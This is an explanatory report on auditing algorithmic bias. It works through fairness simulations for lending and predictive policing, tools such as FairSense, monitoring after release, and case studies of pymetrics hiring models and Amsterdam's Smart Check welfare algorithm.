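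The researchers also ran the model on American credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. When the lender lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repayment, requiring equal approval rates lowered Black borrowers' average score. When it lost ten times as much as it earned, the same requirement did not lower their average score, because the lender was so cautious with everyone that it approved few risky borrowers even with equal rates. Requiring equal true positive rates did not lower their average score in either case.

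However, Liu and colleagues found conditions in which requiring equal true positive rates harms a group that equal approval rates would help. The requirement can even lead a lender to make fewer loans to a disadvantaged group than it would if it considered only profit.

The results also depend on the accuracy of the scores. If a lender underestimates a group's ability to repay, the extra borrowers approved under a fairness requirement are more likely to repay than their scores indicate, so the requirement is less likely to do harm. An auditor who has found this kind of error in a training data review should include it in the simulation.

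The model covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal has no effect on an applicant's score. It also tracks the group's average score, so a small rise could hide serious losses for the people who default.

### What changes over many rounds

D'Amour and colleagues extended the lending model to many rounds in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), using a Google toolkit for building simulations. In *ML-fairness-gym*, Srinivasan (2020) describes how a lender can have equal true positive rates every year but unequal rates overall, which could easily mislead an auditor. The invented figures below count only applicants who would have repaid.

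| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Both years | 290 of 400 (72.5%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) |

The lender treated the groups equally each year, but most of Group B's good applicants applied in the year the lender was strict. An auditor should report both the yearly and the combined figures, since either alone could be misleading.

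Repeated rounds can also change which policy is best for the lender. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, show mathematically when a fairer policy is better for the lender as well, once people's scores have responded to it. The common assumption that fairness costs a lender money therefore does not always hold. One of the fairness rules they study aims to help the worse-off group without lowering anyone else's approval rate. Under this rule, a lender that gives fairness little weight would do better to give it more if disadvantaged applicants at its break-even point would be less costly to it in the next round after a loan than after a refusal.

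In the example above, a borrower at the break-even point of 0.8 gains 30 points on average, so this condition is plausible. If the fairness rule can also lower approvals in the advantaged group, the lender's gains from one group must outweigh its losses from the other.

Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that a lender's predictions can become more accurate because its applicants have become less creditworthy. If nearly everyone in a group defaults, defaults are easy to predict. An auditor who sees accuracy improve over several rounds should therefore check whether the applicants have become less creditworthy.

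People may also respond by giving up. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate applicants who stop applying after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to their peers. If qualified people in one group stop applying, the approval rate among those who remain no longer reflects how the lender has treated the group. A simulation in which everyone keeps applying would not show this effect.

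### Feedback loops in predictive policing

Some police forces send patrols to places where a program predicts crime will happen. The patrols record the crimes they see, and the program learns from these records, so its predictions may keep sending police back to the same areas whatever their real crime rates.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this feedback loop in 2016. They fed drug-crime records from Oakland, California, into the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program. The Markup (2021) reported that the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The American Mathematical Society notes that estimated drug use was similar across racial groups. When Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find additional crime wherever they were sent, the algorithm predicted more and more crime in the same places.

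Critics objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime and that the simulation placed drug use in people's homes, although they also take drugs elsewhere. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac reply that they chose drugs because health surveys provide a measure of drug use that does not depend on the police. They also point out that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home, and argue that the feedback loop would arise wherever people took drugs. This is a good defence of the result about feedback, but the result about which neighbourhoods police over-targeted still depends on the estimated locations.

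Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop with a simple model in which one officer covers two areas:

1. Fill an urn with red balls for Area A and black balls for Area B, in proportion to past recorded crime.
2. Each day, draw a ball at random, send the officer to that area and put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.
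4. Repeat.

If n is the number of balls for an area and λ is the chance of finding a crime there, the chance that the next new ball is red is:

n_A λ_A ÷ (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

The number of balls of each colour already in the urn affects which colour is drawn next, so early differences tend to persist. If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of the officer's time depends on the starting balls and on luck, so the program does not reliably reach an even split. If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in Area A and 11% in Area B, the officer eventually spends almost every day in Area B, although a split in proportion to crime would send the officer there only 52% of the time.

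Ensign and colleagues repeated the experiment with Oakland data, starting with the number of past drug incidents in each area's police records.

| Areas compared | Past recorded incidents | Estimated drug incidents per day | First area's share of estimated drug incidents | First area's long-run share of police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two areas with the most records | 609 and 379 | 3.69 and 2.82 | 56.7% | 100% |
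| The area with the most records and a random area | 609 and 7 | 3.69 and 2.36 | 61.0% | 100% |

In the second comparison, one area had 87 times as many recorded incidents but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug crime.

Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop because they enter the records no matter where the police are. If these reports count as much as the crimes that officers discover, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first area in the top row about 60% of the police, close to its 56.7% share of estimated crime. But this assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the same rate. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which reporting rates varied. The program predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported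 less, whatever the actual crime rate.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that requires no change to the program. If police spend 90% of their time in Area A and 10% in Area B, the operator discards 90% of the crimes police discover in A and 10% of those in B. If the two areas have equal crime rates, equal numbers of records remain, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. In simulations, this brought PredPol's predictions close to the right proportions on average, though they still varied widely. The correction may fail if officers notice or record crime differently in different areas.

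### Comparing the simulations with a real trial

A trial in Los Angeles gave a less worrying result. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed arrests in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol, selected by either an algorithm or a police analyst. The choice between the two was random, and the officers did not know which had been used.

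The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts', but more crime took place there too. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third.

This evidence is valuable because it comes from real patrols, but it does not refute the simulations. The algorithm used reports of burglary and car crime, which mostly come from victims, whereas Lum and Isaac studied drug crime. The trial compared the algorithm with human analysts, whose choices may also have been biased. It alternated between the two methods from day to day, so both used much the same crime records and any slow drift in those records would have affected both. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop the algorithm, so they had an interest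 in the result.

Semsar and colleagues compared predictive policing with an older method, hot spots policing, in a 300-day simulation of Baltimore. Hot spots policing, which sends officers where past crime was high, also created feedback loops. On average, predictive policing was more accurate and less biased, but its bias grew faster, so it might become the more biased method in a longer simulation. In some versions, police became concentrated in White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the pattern in Oakland, so a city cannot assume that another city's results apply to it.

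### FairSense

The early simulations each tested a few hand-picked cases. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that runs many combinations of settings and identifies the ones that matter most. The developer chooses a fairness measure and supplies both the choices the operator controls, such as the type of model, and uncertain facts about the world, such as how far a default lowers a credit score.

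Chance affects each run, because simulated people with the same prospects can have different luck. FairSense therefore repeats each combination until the average result is stable enough. Its stopping rule is:

1.96 × s ÷ (m × √n) < 0.05

Here n is the number of runs, m is their average result and s is the standard deviation. The rule stops the runs when the margin of error is below 5% of the average. Suppose the gap between two groups grows by 4 percentage points on average. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, 25 runs are enough, but if it is 2 points, the tool needs 385. When the average effect is close to zero, the rule can require a huge number of runs, so an auditor may prefer a fixed margin, such as half a point.

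She and her colleagues tried the tool on lending, policing and a program that estimates patients' risk of opioid addiction. In the opioid example, a doctor gives too little pain relief to a patient with a high risk score. The patient then visits more doctors, which raises the score further.

| | Lending | Opioid risk | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Black and White applicants | Men and women | City districts |
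| Combinations of settings | 768 | 168 | 105 |
| Total runs | 6,844 | 1,780 | 2,304 |
| Measure of unfairness | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average risk scores | Relative difference in predicted hot spots |
| Average change over the simulation | Up 3.2 percentage points | From 0.3% to 2.9% | From 0.7% to 21.5% |
| Most influential setting | Whether the lender maximises profit or equalises true positive rates | Type of model | Share of crimes that police discover outside hot spots |
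| Variation in results due to that setting | 77% | 97% | 69% |

The tool finds the most influential settings by fitting a regression, a formula that predicts unfairness from individual settings and pairs of settings. In each example, one setting accounted for most of the variation in unfairness that the regression could measure, and many others hardly mattered. This helps an auditor with a limited budget decide what to study first. In the policing example, it would make sense to start with how much crime police miss outside the hot spots.

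In the lending simulation, the gap in approval rates grew less when the lender maximised profit than when it equalised true positive rates, and She and colleagues conclude that the profit-maximising lender is fairer in the long term. But their measure is the largest increase in the gap since the start. A lender whose gap goes from 20 to 21 percentage points would score better than one whose gap goes from 5 to 10, even though the first lender's gap is wider throughout. An auditor should also report the gap at the start and at the end.

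Running every combination can take a long time, as in the policing example, which took almost 119 hours. FairSense can instead select a smaller set that still includes every possible pair of values. For ten yes-or-no settings, 12 of the 1,024 combinations can cover every pair. In the lending example, this cut the number of combinations from 768 to 33 and the time from 2.3 hours to six minutes, and produced a similar ranking of the settings.

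### Several decision-makers

Most of these simulations have a single decision-maker, but people often depend on several. Lazri and colleagues provide three simulated environments, called MAFEs, in which different organisations affect the same population.

| Environment | Who makes decisions | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | Three parts of a lender | Whom to approve, when to pay out the money and how to adjust debts |
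| Healthcare | Insurer, hospital and central planner | Insurance prices, who gets a bed, and spending on hospitals, public health and subsidies |
| Education | University admissions office, university budget office, employer and central planner | Who gets a place, how the university spends its money, salaries and public funding |

This design lets an auditor look for harm that no single organisation would notice. For example, an insurer might offer people in two regions the same price, but people in one region could still die more often because their hospital has too few beds. Auditing the insurer's program alone would not reveal the problem.

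MAFE adds up the counts for the whole simulation before it calculates each group's rate, so it does not report equality just because the rates matched in each separate year. In Lazri and colleagues' demonstration, however, all the organisations share the same goals, whereas a real insurer may want to cut costs while a hospital wants to treat more patients. The software allows for conflicting goals, but the auditor has to work out what they are.

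### When to believe a simulation

A simulation's conclusion can be no more reliable than its response rule. Liu and colleagues assumed the 75-point gain and 150-point loss in their example for illustration, so their results show a possible outcome and don't measure what happened to American borrowers.

A lender can often replace such assumptions with measurements, for example by comparing past applicants who scored just above its approval threshold with those who scored just below. The two groups are nearly alike apart from the decision, so the difference in their later credit scores is a good estimate of a loan's effect. But this estimate applies only near the old threshold. A new policy might approve people with much lower scores, who could respond differently.

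The auditor can next test whether the simulation reproduces past outcomes. For example, the auditor could start with a lender's applicants from 2018, apply the rule the lender used then, and compare the simulated scores for 2023 with the real ones in each group. A poor match would show that the model is wrong somewhere, but a good match is weaker evidence that it is right, because two response rules can fit the same history and still give different predictions for a new policy.

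She and colleagues did not compare FairSense's results with real outcomes. They argue that a full check would mean deploying a system in every possible configuration, which would be very difficult and ethically questionable. Instead, they note that their lending and policing results agree with those of Liu and colleagues and Ensign and colleagues. This agreement suggests that the software works as intended, but it is little evidence that the predictions are accurate, because FairSense took many of its assumptions from the same line of research. A smaller test, checking one configuration against past records, would be more informative.

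The auditor should also test how much the assumptions can change before the conclusion changes. The table applies four response rules to the extra borrowers in the lending example. Under every rule, repayment raises the score by 75 points.

| Score change after a default | Score change after a refusal | Chance of repayment at which a loan breaks even | Effect of a loan compared with a refusal, 75% chance of repaying | Effect of a loan compared with a refusal, 50% chance of repaying |
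|---|---|---|---|---|
| −75 | 0 | 50% | +37.5 | 0 |
| −150 | 0 | 67% | +18.75 | −37.5 |
| −300 | 0 | 80% | −18.75 | −112.5 |
| −150 | −30 | 53% | +48.75 | −7.5 |

Lending to people with a 50% chance of repaying doesn't help them under any of these rules, so that conclusion is fairly secure. Whether a loan helps people with a 75% chance depends on the penalty for default, which the auditor would need to measure before recommending a policy. The last row represents applicants who apply elsewhere after a refusal, which can lower their scores because each lender's credit check is recorded on their credit report.

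Changing a model's numbers cannot reveal a process that the model leaves out. It can also be unclear which part of a model produced the result. Semsar and colleagues criticise an earlier simulation study that attributed hot spots to a policing algorithm. Only ten areas in the simulation received any police, so the hot spots might have appeared because there were too few officers. An auditor can test this explanation by changing one part of the model at a time, for example by adding officers while keeping the algorithm the same.

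### Simulated people based on language models

Researchers have begun to replace fixed response rules with language models that simulate individuals. An auditor could give a model a description of an applicant and a refusal letter, then ask what the applicant would do next. Its output might include reactions that nobody thought to write rules for, such as appealing, asking a relative to apply or giving up on banks.

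The main evidence on whether such simulated people resemble real ones comes from surveys. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered questions from a long-running social survey in the role of each participant. The model matched participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. Its accuracy also varied less across racial and political groups than that of a version given only demographic descriptions.

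Results are worse when the model has little information about each person. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, asked ChatGPT to answer political questions as people with given characteristics. The average answers were close to those in a real survey, but individual answers varied too little, and the relationships between characteristics and opinions were often wrong. The results also changed when the researchers reworded the prompt or repeated the test three months later.

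Both studies tested models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. Answering a survey is also a different task from predicting how losing a loan or a job will change someone's life, and this is the larger problem for a bias audit. If a stereotype in the model makes simulated people from one group more likely to default or give up, the simulation will show that group doing badly whatever the lender does.

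An auditor should test simulated people against the recorded behaviour of real applicants, separately for each group, using records the model has not seen. Until the simulated people pass this test, they are more useful for suggesting possible responses than for estimating how common those responses are.

### Monitoring after release

Once a system is in use, its operator can observe the effects directly. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that auditors should monitor systems continuously because many important behaviours appear only after release, when the population changes or users adapt. They propose treating fairness as a limit the system must stay within and regularly estimating the risk that the system has crossed it.

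| | Simulation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| When it can start | Before anyone is affected | After release |
| Source of people's responses | Assumptions or past measurements | What people actually do |
| Comparison with other policies | The auditor can run as many as they like | Requires a trial or a similar population without the system |
| Main risk | The model of the world is wrong | Harm occurs before anyone detects it |

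The two methods work best together. She and colleagues recommend using data from a deployed system to check and update the simulation. Suppose a lender approves 400 people because a simulation assumed that they had a 75% chance of repaying, but only 260 (65%) repay. The 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 70%, so the assumption was too optimistic. But this range includes the break-even point of two-thirds, so the lender still cannot tell whether the loans raised or lowered these borrowers' scores on average. It could tighten its rule for new applicants while it collects more data.

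Monitoring is slow when outcomes take a long time to appear. Liu and colleagues, for example, used credit data that tracked defaults over 18 to 24 months. An operator can look at early signs, such as missed payments, but these signs may not predict defaults equally well in every group. Frequent checks also require a statistical method designed for repeated testing.

Monitoring can make a feedback loop look like accurate prediction. If a program sends police to one area and they record more crime there, its predictions will match the records. To find out whether crime is really higher there, the auditor needs data that do not depend on the program's decisions, such as a survey of victims or records from patrols sent to random areas. Similarly, a lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. Such experiments are harder to justify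 when the stakes are higher, as in Valdrighi and colleagues' example of deciding bail by tossing a coin.

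## Two systems followed through the stages

Researchers and journalists have followed two systems from their training data to their decisions about real people. One, made by the company pymetrics, uses online games to screen job applicants. The other, built by the city of Amsterdam, selected welfare applications for investigation. Both developers worked to prevent bias, and both systems passed tests, but later data showed disparities.

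### What the pymetrics models learned from

Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, altruism and planning. A model then scores how they played. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the company trains a model for an employer using at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database of past players as negative examples.

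The label therefore records whether somebody already works for the employer, not whether they would do the job well. Some of the people behind the random profiles might be excellent at it. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues write in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that the employees are supposed to be high performers, chosen using the employer's performance data. That makes the label more relevant to the job, but it still depends on the employer's judgement, and the positive examples cannot include good candidates whom the employer rejected. If most of the chosen employees belong to one group, the model may learn how that group tends to play.

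A model could do this without any data on race or sex, because gameplay differs between groups. In the dataset that Wilson and colleagues examined, 30% of the 64 gameplay features differed significantly between men and women under one statistical test, and 47% under another. Between pairs of racial groups, 18% to 33% of the comparisons showed a significant difference. A proxy test would measure how accurately a model could guess a person's group from all the features together, which these figures don't show.

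A training data review could have raised these concerns, but settling them would have been hard. The training sets contained no demographic information, and employers may be unwilling to disclose their employees' race or sex. The samples are also tiny. If 6% of 50 employees are Black, the model has three Black employees to learn from.

### The audit before release

Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players with equal numbers from each protected group. The model had to reach an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for both race and sex. If no version passed, the company did not release a model.

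In 2020 pymetrics paid Northeastern University to audit this process. The auditors took payment in advance, published the contract and kept their planned tests secret from the company. Four of the eight people who wrote the resulting paper worked for pymetrics, though the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

The auditors read the code behind seven completed models and confirmed that the standard process did not use demographic data as an input. They also tried to get a biased model past the checks by feeding in manipulated employee data, but every attempt failed. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded in their report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, that pymetrics had passed and that its process produced models that conform to the four-fifths rule.

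That conclusion was broader than the tests supported. By agreement, the auditors did not examine combined groups, such as Black women, or question the company's choice of fairness measure. The biggest gap was the reference group, which consisted of past players who had volunteered their race and sex, rather than the people who would apply for each job. A model could recommend Black and White players at equal rates in that group and still recommend Black and White applicants at different rates for an engineering job in one city. Wilson and colleagues saw this risk and considered the checks that pymetrics said it ran on models already in use a reasonable safeguard, but they did not audit those checks.

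### Pooled results and job-by-job results

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the company's records for December 2018 to December 2022. Their agreement let pymetrics remove confidential information from the paper but not block its publication. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. For each application, the researchers could see whether the model had recommended the applicant. They treated "not recommended" as a rejection, since employers with thousands of applicants seldom look beyond those recommended.

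The company's researchers had already published selection rates that passed the four-fifths rule, and the new study found similar results when it pooled every application. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90.

The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They also corrected for the number of tests, limiting the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

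| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all applications pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions showing adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Further applications recommended if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

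Without the correction, the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 82 to 136, or 17.6% of positions. The uncorrected figure may matter more to a regulator, who has no reason to adjust for hundreds of other tests when investigating a single employer.

The affected positions received a much larger share of Black applicants' applications than their number would suggest. This may be partly because gaps are easier to detect where more people apply.

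Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains the effect of pooling with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Here is a version with invented numbers:

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Group B's rate ÷ Group A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 120 of 200 (60%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 1.17 |
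| Finance job | 180 of 300 (60%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs pooled | 300 of 500 (60%) | 270 of 500 (54%) | 0.90 |

The pooled ratio passes easily and the warehouse results are good, but a Group B applicant for the finance job has half the chance of a Group A applicant.

Pooling can also produce a false alarm. Suppose 80% of each group's applicants are accepted for the warehouse job and 40% for the finance job. If 80 of Group A's 100 applicants apply for the warehouse job and 80 of Group B's 100 apply for the finance job, the pooled rates are 72% and 48%. The ratio is 0.67, although both groups have the same acceptance rate within each job.

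Grouping the positions into broad occupations still left most of the disparities undetected. In management, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, yet five of the 34 positions tested showed adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation that failed as a whole.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling misreads the US guidelines, which were written to examine one employer's jobs. Their argument is persuasive and also relevant to audits under New York City's hiring law. But only 44% of the 1,746 positions had enough data for Black applicants, so an auditor who tested only by position could not assess the rest. For positions with few applicants, it would make sense to combine similar jobs at the same employer and report how many positions still can't be tested.

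Results were worse for combinations of race and sex, which the earlier audit had excluded. Nearly 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. This figure may be inflated, because the comparison is with the most selected combination of race and sex, and with more groups the highest rate is more likely to be high by chance.

The test before release and the pooled comparison were both falsely reassuring. Bommasani and colleagues did not establish why models that passed the first test failed later. One likely reason is that the real applicants differed from the reference group. Another is that a model selected because it just clears 0.8 with one set of people can easily fall below 0.8 with another. Pymetrics had told the earlier auditors that it would withdraw any model that failed on real applicants. Whether or not it did so, 39,986 applications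 from Black applicants went to positions where the model showed adverse impact against them.

### Rejection by every employer

Pymetrics kept each applicant's gameplay for 330 days and reused it for later applications, including those to other employers. The researchers also found 42 models that served positions at more than one company, so some applicants received the same score twice.

To see whether this led to repeated rejection, the researchers calculated the share of applicants whom the models rejected for every position they applied to. They compared it with the share expected if each position kept its own rejection rate but the decisions were independent. For example, if four positions each have a 50% rejection rate and the decisions are independent, about 6% of people who apply to all four will be rejected every time. With ten positions, the figure is about 0.1%.

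Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% every time. Of the 522 who applied to exactly ten, they rejected 4% every time, or about 21 people. Overall, the rate of people rejected every time was significantly higher than it would be if the decisions were independent. The figure for ten applications has received the most attention, but the figure for four is more reliable because it comes from a much larger group.

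For comparison, the researchers reanalysed data from the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent invented applications to 108 large American firms. They treated applications as coming from the same person if they shared a name, race, sex and several other characteristics.

| Applications per person | Expected to fail everywhere if employers decide independently | Failed everywhere in the experiment |
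|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |

These rates are high because employers contacted only about a quarter of the applicants. The two columns are close, and a statistical test found no significant difference between them across all numbers of applications. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess rejection in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single vendor.

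The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The experiment's applicants were equally qualified by design, so employers had little reason to agree about which of them to reject. Real applicants vary in quality, and if some are poor candidates for most of the jobs they apply to, independent employers will also tend to reject the same people. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their finding on repeated rejection. A better comparison would follow real people who applied to employers using different vendors.

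### Running every applicant through every model

The researchers also asked what would have happened if people had applied for more jobs. Because a pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same gameplay, the company could use past applicants' gameplay to score them for jobs they had never sought. It did this for a random sample of 1,000 people, and the results cover 939 of them and 495 models.

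Even the least successful applicant received recommendations from 52 of the 495 models, or about 11%. This result is not reassuring on its own, because nobody applies for 495 jobs, and 84% of the people in the full dataset applied for only one.

The researchers therefore tried a more realistic version:

1. Take the models that assessed an applicant in reality, 1.23 on average.
2. Add every model that shared at least one applicant with them. This raises the average to 145.
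3. Draw a fixed number of models at random from this larger set.
4. Count how many applicants all of the drawn models reject.

Applicants had to submit 25 applications each before fewer than 0.1% of them were rejected everywhere, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. A recommendation only puts an applicant in front of a recruiter, so getting an interview would take more applications.

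This is mostly large-scale black-box testing, although the researchers call it a simulation. An impact simulation could start from these results and add the effects of rejection, such as people running out of savings or giving up the search.

### How far the pymetrics findings reach

The largest gap in the data is race, which is missing for about 60% of applicants. Pymetrics had told the earlier auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey. The difference may arise because each employer decides whether Pymetrics can collect such data. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low because they could not count affected applicants who left the question blank or test positions where too few people answered. That is reasonable for the totals, but the impact ratio for a single position could be wrong in either direction if the people who answered differ from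 those who didn't.

The study covers one vendor, which uses games rather than résumés, and the study's data end in 2022. The researchers do not know how each employer used the recommendations. They also could not test whether the models predict job performance or whether a less discriminatory alternative was available, so the results do not establish that any employer broke the law. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

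### Amsterdam's training data

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review story republished by the Pulitzer Center. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over this decision from caseworkers. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases.

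The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The developers left out sex, age and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two problems with these data. First, the city admitted that its staff had to interpret what the label "investigation-worthy" meant. If they had applied it more readily to foreigners, the model could have learned to do the same. Second, more than half of the training records had this label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

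The second problem can ruin a model's performance. Suppose a model flags 70% of the cases that merit investigation and 30% of those that do not. The table shows the results for 1,000 applications.

| | Half merit investigation | 7% merit investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 49 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 279 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 30% | 85% |

The model is the same in both columns. An auditor who compared the training records with ordinary applications could have warned the city about this before anyone ran the model.

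### How the city defined fairness

The city decided to equalise the "false positive share", which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. Its reasoning was that a needless investigation is the main harm, so the groups should bear that burden equally. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
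|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by every measure except the last, which showed it was harder on Dutch ones. The city's measure shows a gap of only four percentage points, while the ordinary false positive rate, in the third row, shows an 18-point gap in the risk to people who did not merit investigation. The two gaps differ because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants did not merit investigation. An applicant who has done nothing wrong would probably care more about the third row than the second.

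### Testing and reweighting

Before using the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also checked its caseworkers' decisions for bias, which gave it a baseline that few organisations have before they introduce a model.

The first model was biased against people with a migration background, so the city reweighted the training records. Among the cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among the other cases. The reweighting adjusted only for nationality and left the questionable labels unchanged.

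The table shows which groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged at each step.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western almost twice as likely as Western | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Roughly equal | Men, much as before |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

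The city decided to go ahead based on the third row. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still includes this statement, although it also marks the system as out of use.

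The correction had side effects even before the pilot. The gap in the share of wrong flags grew substantially, as expected when base rates differ. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap too. The city missed this because it had not compared applicants with and without children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a correction for nationality might leave bias against groups defined by more than one trait, such as migrant women.

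The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, doubted that the city should build such a system at all. No bias test could have answered this more basic objection. The council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights, and that using an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its members had persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but not to stop the experiment.

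### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, this time with real consequences. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which fits the mismatch in the training data. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected for the 2023 applicants, or they may have differed from the applicants in the earlier test.

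Chance could also have contributed to the relative difference between men and women, which does not by itself show how strong the evidence is. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the z statistic would be 1.4, which is not significant. The same relative difference with rates of 20% and 24.4% would be significant, with a z statistic of 2.1.

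Accounts of the pilot differ on whether the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. According to the MIT Technology Review story, a human reviewed each application at the same time. Lighthouse Reports, which worked on the same investigation, says in its methodology that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so no direct comparison was possible. If the second account is right, the city gave up the comparison with caseworkers, the most useful part of its earlier test, when the results began to affect people.

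The journalists' own analysis also has limits. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' code and returned the totals. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind that Lighthouse Reports knows of. Other auditors could copy it, but they would have to trust the organisation they are auditing. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, though the differences did not change the main findings.

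### Why Amsterdam stopped

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed so much bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to test and improve the model, but conceded that the city could not say for certain that it was not discriminating. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

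Nobody ran an impact simulation. The closest thing was a projection that the model would spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million. This was also falsely reassuring, because it depended on the model finding more problems with fewer investigations. A simulation with a range of assumptions could have shown how quickly the benefits would disappear if the model flagged too many people. It could also have estimated how much delayed payments and home visits would harm each group.

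In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that discrimination can only really be determined once it has occurred. Amsterdam's experience partly supports this, since the final pattern of bias appeared only in live use. But the test on past applications found the first model's bias against migrants before it had affected anyone.

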